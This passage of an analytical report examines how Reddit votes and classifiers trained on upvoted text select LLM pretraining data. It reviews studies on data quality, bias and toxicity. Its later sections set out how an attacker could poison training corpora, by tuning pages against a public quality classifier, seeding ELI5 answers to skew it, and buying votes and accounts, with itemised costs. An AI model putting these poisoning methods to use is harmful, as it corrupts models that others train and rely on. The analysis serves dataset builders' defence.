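To see how much the positive examples mattered, the team trained other classifiers on more traditional sources. They filtered the same pool with each classifier and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 140 billion tokens from each filtered set. The main measure, CORE, averages 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect model gets 100. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gets about 25.

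| Positive examples | Share of pages kept | CORE | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 10% | 41.0 | 29.2 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books (similar to GPT-3's) | 10% | 37.5 | 24.4 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 | 27.0 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 | 25.0 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 15% | 39.8 | 27.2 |
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 | 20% | 38.7 | 24.2 |

The classifier trained on OpenWebText2, the pages that passed the aggregate Reddit threshold, came last on CORE. It may have been worse than using no classifier. In another experiment at the same scale, a model trained without the classifier step scored 38.3 on CORE. The filtered model in that experiment scored 41.0 on CORE and 29.2 on MMLU, exactly as in the table, so the settings were probably the same. If so, the OpenWebText2 classifier lowered the CORE score by 3.6 points. The team notes that it could not study how much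 results vary between runs, so small gaps between the rows may be due to chance.

This result is evidence against the idea that upvoted links are a good general model of quality, at least for a filter this strict. It doesn't show that upvoted links make poor training data, because the experiment used OpenWebText2 only to train the classifier. The choice of tests may also have affected the result, since many of them consist of questions, where a filter that favors clear explanations could have an advantage.

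The success of ELI5 also doesn't show that votes work as a filter. The team changed the text format and the subreddit and added OpenHermes at the same time. The comparison included no classifier trained on ELI5 alone, or on ELI5 answers picked without regard to votes.

A more basic reason for doubt is that the negative examples were ordinary web pages rather than answers that people had voted down. The classifier therefore learned to distinguish ELI5 answers and instructions from typical web pages, which didn't require it to distinguish good answers from bad ones. A confident, friendly but wrong explanation uses much the same vocabulary as a correct one. The GPT-3 classifier has the same limitation, because it compared WebText with the crawl rather than with links that had scored below 3.

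A builder could measure what the votes add by training a second classifier on low-scoring ELI5 answers and running both classifiers over the same crawl. If they keep mostly the same pages, the selection depends mainly on the choice of subreddit rather than on the votes.

The *DataComp-LM* team also tested a different measure of popularity, PageRank. This method, which was behind Google's original search engine, treats a link from one site to another as something like a vote. The team divided the crawl into five groups by the PageRank of their sites and trained a small model on each. None of these models beat one trained on a mixture of all five groups.

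### Who still uses these filters

In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) call the DCLM classifier the "prevailing quality filter" and describe it as widely used on Common Crawl. Votes cast years ago on ELI5 answers therefore still indirectly influence which pages enter new training sets, including pages written long after the voting ended.

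Ma and colleagues also found that, compared with their own method, which looks for pages unlike those already chosen, the DCLM classifier kept too little text related to code, and models trained on its selection did worse on programming tests. They have an interest in this result because they are proposing an alternative, and their models were small, at 1.1 billion parameters. But the result is what one would expect from a classifier trained on simple explanations, and the DCLM team had itself reported weaker results on code and mathematics, which it attributed to its focus on language understanding.

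*Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes another refined version of Common Crawl. Its developers also released their recipes and classifiers in NeMo Curator, a software package for preparing data, so outsiders can look up how they selected pages and whether upvoted text played any part.

There is less evidence that vote thresholds are still being applied directly. Dolma's is the most recent one described here, and its Reddit data end in March 2023. Because Reddit is closing public access to its data, a research group would need a license or someone else's archive to apply the same rule to newer comments.

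How the largest companies use votes is mostly unknown. Soldaini and colleagues found in 2024 that the developers of GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude had disclosed little or nothing about their training data, not even its size. The makers of Llama 2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen had released their models but neither the data nor enough detail to reproduce it. Without such details, outsiders can't tell whether a company uses a vote threshold, a classifier trained on upvoted text, both or neither. A license for Reddit's data gives a company access to the votes but doesn't show whether it filters by them.

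### How the attack changes

An attacker facing a direct threshold needs votes, but he can write almost anything that passes the basic checks on length, language and abuse. If a classifier selects the text instead, he needs no votes or accounts, only a page that the crawler visits and that resembles the positive examples.

An attacker can easily test a page against a public classifier before publishing it. He can download the DCLM classifier, rate a random sample of crawled pages and note the rating that only the top 10% reach. He can then revise his own page until it rates safely above that level. He also knows which style to imitate, a question followed by a patient answer in everyday words. Because fastText averages over all the words in a document, one planted sentence in a long explanation will barely change the rating. The filter would still block a crude advertisement repeated 50 times,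 so he has to write something that reads well or have a language model write it.

If the developer keeps the classifier private, as OpenAI did with GPT-3's, the attacker has to guess what it will rate highly. But with GPT-3, the attacker could also have exploited the random rule by publishing many pages. A page with the worst possible rating had a 1 in 512 chance of being kept, so about 355 such pages would have given an even chance of getting at least one past the filter, provided they differed enough to survive the removal of near-copies.

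An attacker can also try to get his own text included among the positive examples, rather than imitate them. He could post a question on ELI5, write three comments from his own accounts and arrange four votes for one of them. If nobody else took part, that comment would meet all the conditions. But one example among roughly 100,000 from ELI5 would be too few to change the classifier noticeably. To supply 1% of them, he would need 1,000 such comments and 4,000 votes that survive until the snapshot.

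Unlike text that passes a direct threshold, the attacker's answers would not themselves enter the training corpus, but they could raise the classifier's ratings of any page that used the same unusual words, such as a product name that rarely appears among the negative examples. How many planted answers this would take is an open question. The effect could last for years, because developers keep reusing a classifier once it works well. An attacker who starts now is too late to influence the DCLM classifier, which has already been trained, and would have to guess which subreddit the next team will choose.

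## Checking what a vote threshold lets in and leaves out

A vote threshold is useful only if the pages above it are better training data than the pages below it. That may not be true even when nobody manipulates the votes. Voters may enjoy pages that teach a model little, and good pages may get few votes because few people see them.

### How to test a vote filter

To check a vote threshold, a dataset builder needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on votes. For example, reviewers could rate a random sample of linked pages without seeing their vote scores. The builder can then calculate precision, the share of accepted pages that are good, and recall, the share of good pages that the filter accepts.

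High precision can mislead, because most of the rejected pages may be good too. A fairer figure is the lift:

lift = share of good pages among accepted pages / share of good pages among all pages

Suppose people have linked to 1,000 pages, of which 540 are good. The filter accepts 400 pages, of which 240 are good. Precision is 60%, but the lift is only 60/54, or 1.11. Recall is 240/540, or 44%, so the filter discards more than half of the good pages while raising the share of good pages only from 54% to 60%.

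A more direct test is to train two identical models, one on accepted pages and one on the same amount of text from rejected pages. Both sets should come from links posted on Reddit, because comparing accepted pages with an ordinary crawl would also measure the effect of someone choosing to post them. The raw release of OpenWebText2 contains pages on both sides of the threshold, with their scores, so anyone who still has a copy could run this test. None of the studies below makes exactly this comparison, but each tests part of the claim.

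### Models trained on upvoted pages

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, compared several training sets. The main one was C4, which the T5 team made from one month of Common Crawl by removing duplicates, pages with offensive words, and text that was not in sentences.

To imitate WebText, the team kept only the C4 pages whose addresses were on a list from the OpenWebText effort. This left only about 2 GB, because most web pages never appear on Reddit. The team then cleaned 12 months of Common Crawl the same way as C4 and applied the list, which gave 17 GB. C4 itself was 745 GB, more than 40 times larger, from only one month of crawl data.

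The team trained the same model on about 34 billion tokens from each set, then trained it further for each test. GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tests, and SQuAD consists of questions about passages from Wikipedia. Higher scores are better.

| Pretraining data | Size | GLUE | SuperGLUE | SQuAD | English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English crawl text without the cleaning rules | 6.1 TB | 81.46 | 68.04 | 78.78 | 26.55 |
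| C4 | 745 GB | 83.28 | 71.36 | 80.88 | 26.98 |
| Cleaning rules plus Reddit list | 17 GB | 84.03 | 71.40 | 81.42 | 26.80 |
| Cleaning rules plus list of news sites | 35 GB | 83.83 | 72.38 | 80.39 | 26.75 |

The Reddit set did slightly better than C4 on GLUE and SQuAD, about the same on SuperGLUE and slightly worse on translation. This is a good result for a set one-fortieth the size, but it doesn't show that the votes were responsible, because the set of news sites involved no votes and did about as well. The T5 team also found that training on a set often helps with tests on similar material. Training on news, for example, raised the score on a test of reading news articles from 68.16 to 73.72. The team didn't train a model on Reddit links with low scores, so the benefit may have come from someone posting the page at all.

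The small size caused no visible harm here because the model trained on each page only about eight times. In a separate experiment, the team trained on smaller portions of C4, repeated many times. Repeating the data 64 times changed little, but repeating it 1,024 times lowered the SuperGLUE score from 71.36 to 64.76.

The T5 experiment is now mainly of historical interest, but it remains more direct evidence about training on upvoted pages themselves than the DataComp-LM tests of 2024. Those tests used larger, more modern models and found that a classifier trained on upvoted links did worse than the alternatives.

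### Unwanted pages above the threshold

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) looked for toxic language in OpenWebText and the unreleased WebText. It used Perspective API, an automated tool that estimates the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make people leave a discussion. It counted a document as toxic if that probability was at least 0.5.

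By this measure, 2.1% of OpenWebText (roughly 170,000 documents) and 4.3% of WebText (roughly 340,000) were toxic. Earlier research put the share of abusive or toxic content online at 0.1% to 3%, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that the two corpora reflect the normal rate. If so, the votes did little to keep toxic pages out. WebText had the higher rate even though OpenAI had also blocked links from a list of offensive subreddits.

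The tool makes mistakes. When three of the researchers read 100 documents from OpenWebText, their judgments matched the tool's 88% of the time. It also tends to overrate the toxicity of texts that mention minorities or use African American English. Since toxic pages are rare, even a modest number of false alarms could inflate the totals.

The team also used Reddit archives to find where people had shared the pages. At least 212,000 documents in OpenWebText, about 3%, had appeared in subreddits that Reddit later banned or quarantined. (Reddit restricts access to a quarantined subreddit but doesn't close it.) WebText has no record of its pages' addresses, so the team searched it for documents that were also in OpenWebText and found at least 2.3 million. About 40,000 of those had appeared in r/The_Donald, which was quarantined at the time of the study, and 4,000 in r/WhiteRights, which Reddit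 had banned.

A threshold of 3 counts votes from these communities the same as any others, so a page can pass because people who share its hostility upvoted it. But a link in a banned subreddit doesn't prove that the page is bad, or that it passed because of votes there. Many of the links led to news articles, and people may have posted the same articles in r/news.

The vote threshold didn't keep out unreliable news either. At least 272,000 of the documents found in both corpora came from news sites that fact-checkers rated as having low or mixed reliability. Gehman and colleagues give this as 12% of the shared documents that had a rating. But 272,000 is 12% of all the shared documents, rated or not, which number about 2.3 million, so the share among rated news pages may be higher. Less reliable sites also tended to have more toxic pages.

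All the figures on subreddits and news sites are lower bounds because the records were incomplete. They include no comparison with the rejected links, so they can't show whether the threshold raised or lowered the share of such pages.

Gehman and colleagues also write that OpenWebText used only links from posts with a score of at least 3. This makes it more likely that OpenWebText's builders applied a threshold, but a passing remark is weaker evidence than a check of the scores would be.

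Newer corpora don't rely on votes to remove abuse. Dolma, for example, also used a list of banned subreddits and a classifier for hateful text.

### Good pages below the threshold

The pages a filter wrongly leaves out are harder to count, because they are missing from the corpus. Gilbert (2013), in *Widespread underprovision on Reddit*, got around this by looking at links that people had submitted more than once. He took some of Reddit's most popular links and found that users had overlooked 52% of them the first time they were submitted.

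"Underprovision" means that too few people do a job everyone relies on, in this case looking through new posts and voting. In an interview for Nieman Lab's *On Reddit, good links rise to the top* (2013), Gilbert argued that sites like Reddit matter because almost everything online is bad and somebody has to sort through it. The article also reports his possible explanations for the missed links, which were the time of day, the submitter's knowledge of Reddit's communities and the wording of the post. A corpus builder can't learn anything about the page from these factors.

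Erik Martin, then Reddit's general manager, replied that the site exists for its readers rather than for the people who submit links. If a link catches on only at the third attempt, he said, "that's not necessarily bad." That is reasonable for readers, who have plenty of other links to look at, but a corpus builder who relies on votes will miss the link if nobody resubmits it.

Gilbert showed that a single submission is an unreliable test even of links that Reddit users like very much. His 52% doesn't measure the share of good pages that a vote threshold rejects, because all of his links eventually became popular and so would have passed. His sample leaves out equally good links that nobody submitted again, or that users kept overlooking. The links were also to images, and people may vote differently on articles, which take longer to read.

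If each submission of a good page has a 52% chance of going unnoticed, independently of the others, a page submitted three times has only a 14% chance (0.52³) of being missed every time. This favors large publishers, because many readers are likely to post the same *New York Times* article, while an equally good page on a small site may be submitted only once. Adding up the scores from each submission, as OpenWebText2 does, increases the advantage.

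A later count supports Mills's finding that many posts get almost no votes. *Over half of all reddit posts go completely ignored* (2015), a blogger's analysis of every Reddit post from August 2014, found that about 52% had a score of 1 or less. The match with Gilbert's figure is a coincidence, because he looked only at popular links. Both results are more than ten years old, and Reddit has since changed how it calculates scores, so today's shares may differ.

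### Whose writing passes

If large publishers have an advantage, they should dominate the resulting corpus. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) found in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that 1% of the 311,000 sites in OpenWebText supplied 75% of its documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, about 1.5% each, followed by the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*.

The researchers' published figures don't quite support their description of mainstream news as the overwhelming majority of the corpus. The ten largest sites supply only about 11% of the documents, and the other common sites include blogging platforms and sports pages. The researchers also don't compare OpenWebText with links that got few votes, so any concentration of mainstream news may come from what people choose to post rather than how they vote.

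For the same study, the researchers rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description and tested the copy. They used equal amounts of OpenWebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books as examples of good text. The copy distinguished these sources from ordinary crawl text with 91.7% accuracy.

They then ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from 1,410 US high school newspapers. The articles share a genre but come from very different places, so they can be used to test whether the classifier rates some communities' writing more highly. It gave higher average ratings to articles from schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas.

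A statistical model of 968 schools separated these influences. Each figure below is the estimated change in a school's average rating, on a 100-point scale, when the other factors stay the same.

| Difference between schools | Change in rating |
|---|---|
| County is entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| 17 percentage points more adults with a college degree | +1.0 |
| Median home value doubles | +1.0 |
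| Number of students doubles | +0.6 |
| School is public instead of private | +1.5 |

The separate effects are small but can add up. The model predicts a gap of about 10 points between a school in an entirely urban county, where 60% of local adults have degrees, and one in an entirely rural county, where 20% do and homes cost half as much. Under GPT-3's rule for keeping pages, raising a page's rating from 0.5 to 0.6 increases its chance of being kept from 2.6% to 4.8%, so a gap of this size could nearly double the share of pages that get through.

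The whole model explains only 14% of the variation between schools, though, and the schools aren't a random sample because they all used the same website template. Subject matter had much larger effects. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election rated about 35 points higher than articles about food.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the ratings with other measures of quality:

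- Articles from reliable and unreliable news sites got similar ratings.
- On 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students, the ratings had a correlation of only 0.12 with the examiners' grades. The essay question mattered far more.
- Prize-winning poetry and plays rated lower than fan fiction.

Votes are only partly responsible for these results, because two-thirds of the good examples came from Wikipedia and books. The test shows what can happen when a builder treats a few popular sources as the standard for good writing, but not how much the Reddit threshold contributed. Many builders have since moved from GPT-3's classifier to the DCLM classifier, which was trained on different examples and may have different biases. The researchers have published their code, so a builder could run a similar check on a newer classifier.

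### Popular posts as junk

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether very popular posts are bad for a model, using a sample of one million public posts from Twitter, now X, written between 2021 and 2023. If very popular posts are harmful, a builder who asks for many more votes because a few are weak evidence of quality could make the training data worse.

A post's popularity was its total number of likes, retweets, replies and quotes. The junk set contained posts with fewer than 30 tokens and a popularity above 500, which put them in the top 3% by popularity. The control set contained posts with more than 100 tokens and a popularity of 0. Each set had about 1.2 million tokens.

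The team continued training four existing models on these posts, then briefly trained them to follow instructions. They used three main tests. ARC-Challenge consists of school science questions, which the models had to answer step by step. RULER tests whether a model can find and combine information in a long text. AdvBench consists of harmful requests, and a higher score means more dangerous answers.

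To separate popularity from length, the team repeated the experiment with sets that differed in only one of them. These are the results for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, with the control set's score first and the junk set's second:

| How the sets differed | ARC-Challenge | RULER | AdvBench risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity and length | 72.1 → 57.2 | 89.7 → 71.0 | 68.0 → 88.8 |
| Popularity only | 70.7 → 54.1 | 83.9 → 70.2 | 64.8 → 71.2 |
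| Length only | 75.2 → 65.2 | 90.1 → 73.2 | 61.2 → 89.8 |

The model trained on posts selected for popularity alone scored 16.6 points lower on the science questions than the one trained on posts that nobody had liked, shared or answered. The popular-post model gave most of its wrong answers without reasoning first. Length mattered more than popularity for long texts, and much more for safety.

Mixing the two kinds of post had intermediate effects. With both criteria in use, the ARC-Challenge score was 71.2 when junk made up 20% of the text, 69.3 at 50% and 64.1 at 80%. The harm was also hard to undo. After ten times as much instruction training, the model still scored 17.3 points below its original level on ARC-Challenge.

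The team also made a second pair of sets by using another model, GPT-4o-mini, to sort posts into junk and high-quality text. The drop on ARC-Challenge was smaller with these sets, from 76.6 to 67.7. A post's popularity therefore gave the researchers information that a judgment of its content did not.

These results don't show that a threshold of 3 is harmful. The experiment compared only posts with no engagement and posts with more than 500 interactions. Popular posts may also differ from ignored ones in their subjects or in who wrote them, and the team didn't control for either. The effect also varied between models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B lost only 4.5 points on ARC-Challenge, and its safety score hardly changed.

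Training a finished model on a small set of tweets also differs from building a corpus from scratch. Even training on the control posts lowered Llama's ARC-Challenge score, which was 77.2 before the experiment. Xing and colleagues say that their findings apply to Twitter and the models they studied, and that other platforms remain an open question.

### Stars and code

Tests on computer code more closely match how dataset builders use thresholds. The Pile's builders required GitHub repositories to have more than 100 stars but didn't test whether this helped.

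*SantaCoder* (Ben Allal, Li and colleagues, 2023) did test a star filter, with a much lower minimum of 5 stars. The filter cut 268 GB of already cleaned Python, Java and JavaScript to about 83 GB. The team trained one model with 1.1 billion parameters on all the cleaned code and another on only the code that passed the filter.

The model trained on starred code was worse in all three languages. On two sets of programming problems, the share it could solve in 100 attempts fell by 3 to 6 percentage points. The team also removed one line from working programs and asked the models to restore it exactly.

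| Training data | Java | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cleaned code | 64% | 61% | 42% |
| Projects with at least 5 stars | 54% | 57% | 37% |

The second model had less code to learn from, but it fell behind early in training, before a shortage of new code should have mattered much. Ben Allal and colleagues conclude that the quality of the selected code also contributed to the gap.

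Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *OpenCoder*, repeated the test with models of 1.5 billion parameters and the same 5-star minimum. The model trained on unfiltered code again performed better, although the one trained on starred code had a lower training loss, meaning it predicted its own training text better. The researchers suspect that starred code is better on average but too similar, so the model is trained on fewer kinds of program.

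Ben Allal and colleagues blame lower quality, while Huang and colleagues blame lower variety. The disagreement may be partly about terminology, because a file can be well written and still add little to a corpus full of similar files.

A star threshold may also leave out useful training data, because people use stars to choose software. Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, surveyed 791 developers and found that three out of four consider the number of stars before they use a project or contribute to it. People choosing software want it to work and to have other users, but a model can learn from a clear solution to an unusual problem even if nobody wants to install the code.

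Huang and colleagues still used stars, along with dates, to decide which copy of a duplicated file to keep. Nearly 75% of the files they collected were exact copies of others. Choosing between copies this way can't reduce the variety of the code, because one copy always stays in the corpus. Both code experiments are some years old and used models that are small by today's standards, but they are better evidence than the untested assumption behind the Pile's 100-star rule.

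### How all these results can be true

A low threshold and a high one measure different things. Suppose N people see a page, a fraction a of them upvote it and a fraction b downvote it. The expected number of net votes is

N × (a − b)

If upvotes exceed downvotes by 2% of viewers, a page needs 100 viewers to get the two net votes that raise its score to 3. With 25,000 viewers, the same page would get 500 net votes, even though its text would be no better.

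A score of 3 suggests that a few people noticed the page and didn't dislike it. A score of 500 usually requires a large audience, which depends on the subject, the title and the time of posting. Jokes, outrage and short messages can also raise the share of viewers who vote. A higher threshold selects more strongly for these properties, some of which may be bad for a model.

A filter's usefulness also depends on what it has to remove. A web crawl is full of menus, error messages and automatically generated pages that nobody would post on Reddit, so even a weak sign of human interest helps. The code that Ben Allal and colleagues filtered was already free of most such rubbish, so stars were mostly used to choose between usable files, and they were a poor guide for that.

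This account fits the evidence but remains a hypothesis, because the studies used different platforms, models and tests. A builder could test it by dividing Reddit links into bands with scores of 1, 3 to 10, 11 to 100 and over 100, then training the same model on equal amounts of text from each. If the account is right, results should improve as scores rise, then level off or get worse.

### Is beating the raw crawl enough?

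Defenders of vote thresholds can reply that a filter this easy to apply can misjudge some pages and still be useful, as long as the result is better than an unfiltered crawl. The T5 experiment supports them, since the Reddit set scored higher than the unfiltered text on all seven measures, including GLUE (84.03 against 81.46).

But the Reddit set had also gone through C4's cleaning rules, and those rules account for most of the improvement. Cleaning alone raised the GLUE score by 1.82 points, and adding the Reddit list raised it by another 0.75. On SuperGLUE, cleaning added 3.32 points and the list only 0.04. The list slightly worsened the results on all three translation tests.

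Simple cleaning rules are also cheap, and they need no data from Reddit. The reply therefore compares vote filters with too weak an alternative, since a builder today could use a cleaned crawl instead. The Reddit list did slightly better than a cleaned crawl on some tests, but code filtered by stars did worse than code cleaned in other ways.

The Reddit list also left far too little text for a modern corpus. Its 17 GB comes to roughly 4.5 billion tokens, which a builder would have to repeat more than 600 times to train on three trillion tokens, the size of Dolma. In the T5 tests, repeating a small set 256 times already lowered the SuperGLUE score by 1.4 points. Upvoted pages can therefore supply only a small part of such a corpus, and the builder must choose the rest another way.

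## What it costs to pass a threshold

An attacker who wants to get his own pages past a vote threshold has to pay for votes, for an account that posts the link and for the page itself:

cost per admitted page = (T − 1 + d) × p / σ + a / m + w

| Symbol | Meaning | How good the figures are |
|---|---|---|
| T | Threshold | Exact, if the builder publishes the rule |
| d | Downvotes expected from other users | Probably near 0 in quiet subreddits |
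| p | Price of one vote | One study of offers from 2016–17, plus sellers' recent claims |
| σ | Survival share | Uncertain, and different from case to case |
| a | Price of a posting account | Mostly sellers' claims |
| m | Pages an account can post before Reddit closes it | Poorly known |
| w | Cost of writing a page and keeping it online | Depends on how good the page has to be |

Reddit supplies the first vote, so the attacker has to arrange T − 1 more, plus one for each downvote. If only half of his votes survive, he needs to arrange twice as many. The formula assumes that no real user upvotes the page, and any real upvotes reduce the number he has to arrange.

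Setting d to 0 is reasonable for a post in a quiet subreddit, because many Reddit posts get no votes from readers.

### Phone numbers and accounts

The most systematic price data cover phone verification. Many sites text a code to each new user's phone, and sellers with large stocks of SIM cards will receive these codes for a fee. Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues built the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these fees daily for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries (*Mapping the online manipulation economy*, 2025).

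The average fee for the year to July 2025 was $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in the United Kingdom and $0.08 in Russia, according to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* (2025). It was far higher in Japan ($4.93) and Australia ($3.24), where SIM cards cost more and buyers have to show photo ID. But high prices in one country do little to protect a site that accepts accounts from anywhere, because an attacker can buy where prices are low.

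These are asking prices, which the researchers collected from several large sellers and weighted by how many verifications each had in stock. When they tested some, attempts to verify US Facebook accounts worked 21% of the time with one big seller and more than 90% of the time with another. If a buyer had to pay for failed attempts too, each working account from the first seller would cost almost five times the advertised price.

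Reddit may be among the 546 platforms in the Cambridge Online Trust & Safety Index, but neither the index's *Methodology* nor the university's announcement names it. In any case, a new Reddit user doesn't need a phone number to sign up. Virtual Curiosities, a small how-to site, lists four options: a phone number, a Google account, an Apple account or an email address. A Reddit product manager also describes the phone as a simpler alternative to a username, email and password, in a customer story published by Twilio, which sells phone verification.

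The Cambridge prices therefore show that accounts are cheap even on sites that check phones, but they don't set a minimum price for a Reddit account. Reddit introduced another check in March 2026. It asks only the accounts it already suspects to prove that a person is behind them, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026).

An attacker can also make accounts himself, in which case *a* is the cost of his time. Vice's *researchers apologize for gaming reddit with fake accounts* describes a team that made accounts by hand and ran 50 in one subreddit. If each account takes two minutes and the attacker values his time at $15 an hour, *a* is 50 cents.

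### Reddit votes

The best evidence on the price of a Reddit vote is about ten years old. For *A black market for upvotes and likes*, Héder (2018) checked a website where clients hire freelancers for very small tasks. Between February 2016 and February 2017, he recorded 7,426 public jobs, 539 of which asked for Reddit upvotes. For those jobs, clients offered $5,434.15 for 77,104 votes, or about 7 cents each. The site's usual 10% fee raised their cost to 7.8 cents a vote.

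The average Reddit job asked for 143 votes and cost about $11. This made Reddit votes relatively cheap, as upvotes and likes on all platforms averaged 11 cents each before the fee. Héder saw no jobs asking for downvotes.

Héder's figures show what clients offered to pay, but not whether Reddit counted the votes. They also come from a single website and exclude its invitation-only jobs. They are still better evidence than a bulk vote seller's advertisement, because Héder recorded offers made to the people who would do the voting.

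Harper and McGregor spent $200 or less on accounts and votes for their two made-up stories, but that total doesn't show how much went to each type of purchase. HotHardware's *Reddit Has A Fake News Problem Too* reports that the stories took first and second place in two popular subreddits, one about the United Kingdom and one for videos. Reaching a score of 3 should therefore cost well under the roughly $100 they spent per story. McGregor later asked marketing agencies what they charged, and one wanted about $1,300 a month for unlimited comments and votes, according to The Hustle's *#Fakecomments*.

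More recent figures come only from sellers. Novaknown copied these list prices from their websites on November 2, 2026:

| Item | Advertised price |
|---|---|
| One upvote | $0.02 |
| New Reddit account | $0.093 |
| Account registered in 2022 | $0.555 |
| One post from an account at least two months old, with more than 500 karma | $15 |

These are unverified claims. The 2 cents is also a starting price, so some buyers may pay more, and a seller who never delivers can ask very little. But the figure isn't implausibly low. According to the index's methodology page, 10,000 likes on social media cost €10, or 0.1 euro cents each. NATO StratCom COE, a research center that buys fake engagement to test platforms, still found it widely available in its sixth yearly test.

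For whole accounts, asking prices can be far above what people pay. *Chameleon Channels* (2025), a study of YouTube accounts that change owners, found 25,404 social media accounts for sale on one marketplace, with an average asking price of about $14,400. Only 1,590 transactions there had a disclosed amount, and those averaged about $730. Part of the gap comes from a few very expensive listings, including 16 at more than $1 million, and the accounts that sold may also have been smaller. Reddit accounts that sell for cents are a very different product, but the study suggests that list prices are not a reliable guide to sale prices.

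Companies that want chatbots to recommend their products now buy Reddit votes too. Search Engine Journal describes an industry that sells them established accounts, upvotes and ghostwritten threads. These customers mostly want chatbots to find and cite a thread when someone asks a question, but the same votes could get a page into a training corpus. More demand could push prices up. The Cambridge researchers found that in the month before national elections, phone verification cost 12% more for Telegram and 15% more for WhatsApp.

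### Worked prices for votes

In the cheapest case, nobody votes the page down (d = 0), every bought vote survives (σ = 1) and a vote costs 2 cents. A threshold of 3 then takes two votes, which cost 4 cents a page, or $40 for 1,000 pages. A threshold of 100 takes 99 votes, which cost $1.98 a page, or $1,980 for 1,000 pages.

The other rows of this table use the price from Héder's study, including the fee, and a hypothetical price of 20 cents, which is ten times the sellers' claim. The 20-cent rows show how much the result would change if the sellers' figure were badly wrong.

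| Price of a vote | Survival share | Votes for one page, T = 3 | Votes for one page, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.02 | 1 | $0.04 | $1.98 |
| $0.02 | 0.5 | $0.08 | $3.96 |
| $0.078 | 1 | $0.16 | $7.68 |
| $0.078 | 0.5 | $0.31 | $15.35 |
| $0.20 | 1 | $0.40 | $19.80 |
| $0.20 | 0.5 | $0.80 | $39.60 |

The costs at each threshold vary by a factor of 20, but even in the last row, a small business could afford the $800 in votes needed to get 1,000 pages past a threshold of 3. The uncertainty matters more at a threshold of 100, where votes for the same 1,000 pages could cost anywhere from about $2,000 to about $40,000.

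Downvotes also matter less at a high threshold. One expected downvote raises the number of votes needed by 50% at a threshold of 3, from two to three, but by only about 1% at a threshold of 100.

The formula is a simplification when some votes disappear. It gives the right average number of votes if Reddit cancels either all of a page's bought votes or none of them. If each vote instead has its own 50% chance of surviving, an attacker who buys four votes per page keeps at least the two he needs in only 11 of 16 cases. He then pays for an average of 5.8 votes per admitted page, rather than the formula's four. At 2 cents a vote, that is about 12 cents instead of 8. He also loses whatever he spent on writing and posting the pages that fail.

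The same prices apply to other filters that use Reddit votes. Getting a comment into Dolma takes as many votes as getting a page into WebText, and the attacker has no website to maintain. The 4,000 votes needed to supply 1% of the ELI5 answers used to train the DCLM classifier would cost $80 at the sellers' price and $310 at Héder's.

Prices for small orders may not hold for very large ones. Filling 1% of a corpus the size of WebText would take 80,000 pages and 160,000 votes. The votes would cost $3,200 at 2 cents each, or $12,400 at Héder's price. But 160,000 is more than twice the number of Reddit votes that clients sought on Héder's site in a year, so a buyer might have to use several suppliers or pay more to attract enough voters.

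### When votes are not the main cost

At a low threshold, the account can cost more than the votes. If an attacker uses a 55.5-cent account for only one page, the account costs nearly 14 times as much as two 2-cent votes. The two costs are equal if the attacker can use the account for about 14 pages. At a threshold of 100, the votes cost more even if the attacker needs a new account for every page.

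Including the $15 post would greatly change the estimate, since it costs as much as 750 votes at the sellers' price. The post might be worth buying to reach a subreddit that blocks accounts with little karma. But Radford and colleagues didn't require WebText's links to come from such subreddits, so an attacker could have posted in a less strict one.

Writing the pages can cost even more. Dataset builders remove near-copies, so the attacker needs a different text for each page. A page might cost a few cents if software writes the text and the attacker puts all the pages on one website, but it costs $10 if a person spends half an hour writing it at $20 an hour.

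The next table combines these costs in two illustrative cases. In the low-cost case, votes cost 2 cents each and all survive, a 9.3-cent account posts ten pages, and each page costs 2 cents to produce. In the high-cost case, votes cost 20 cents each and half survive, every page needs its own 55.5-cent account, and a person writes the text.

| Case | Threshold | Votes | Account | Page | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
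| Low-cost | 3 | $0.04 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $0.07 |
| Low-cost | 100 | $1.98 | $0.01 | $0.02 | $2.01 |
| High-cost | 3 | $0.80 | $0.56 | $10.00 | $11.36 |
| High-cost | 100 | $39.60 | $0.56 | $10.00 | $50.16 |

At a threshold of 100, votes are the largest cost in both cases. At a threshold of 3, they make up just over half of the total in the low-cost case but only 7% in the high-cost case. This limits what a builder gains by raising the threshold. Going from 3 to 100 multiplies the number of votes by almost 50, but the total cost by 29 in the low-cost case and about 4 in the high-cost case.

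Under EleutherAI's aggregate rule, a page can pass with three submissions and no votes, so the cost of votes can fall to zero. In the low-cost case, three posts use 3 cents' worth of the account instead of 1, and the total falls from 7 cents to 5. The saving is tiny, but the method also leaves no suspicious votes for a dataset builder to find.

The formula also leaves out costs that don't depend on the number of pages. Harper and McGregor's test took them a few hours, partly because they had to find sellers. Three hours at $20 an hour would be $60, more than the $40 that votes for 1,000 pages would cost at the sellers' price. A well-known company also risks bad publicity, which could cost it far more than the votes. Search Engine Journal warns that brands caught faking support on Reddit will be written about. That risk does little to deter someone without a public reputation.

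### What stars on GitHub cost and promote

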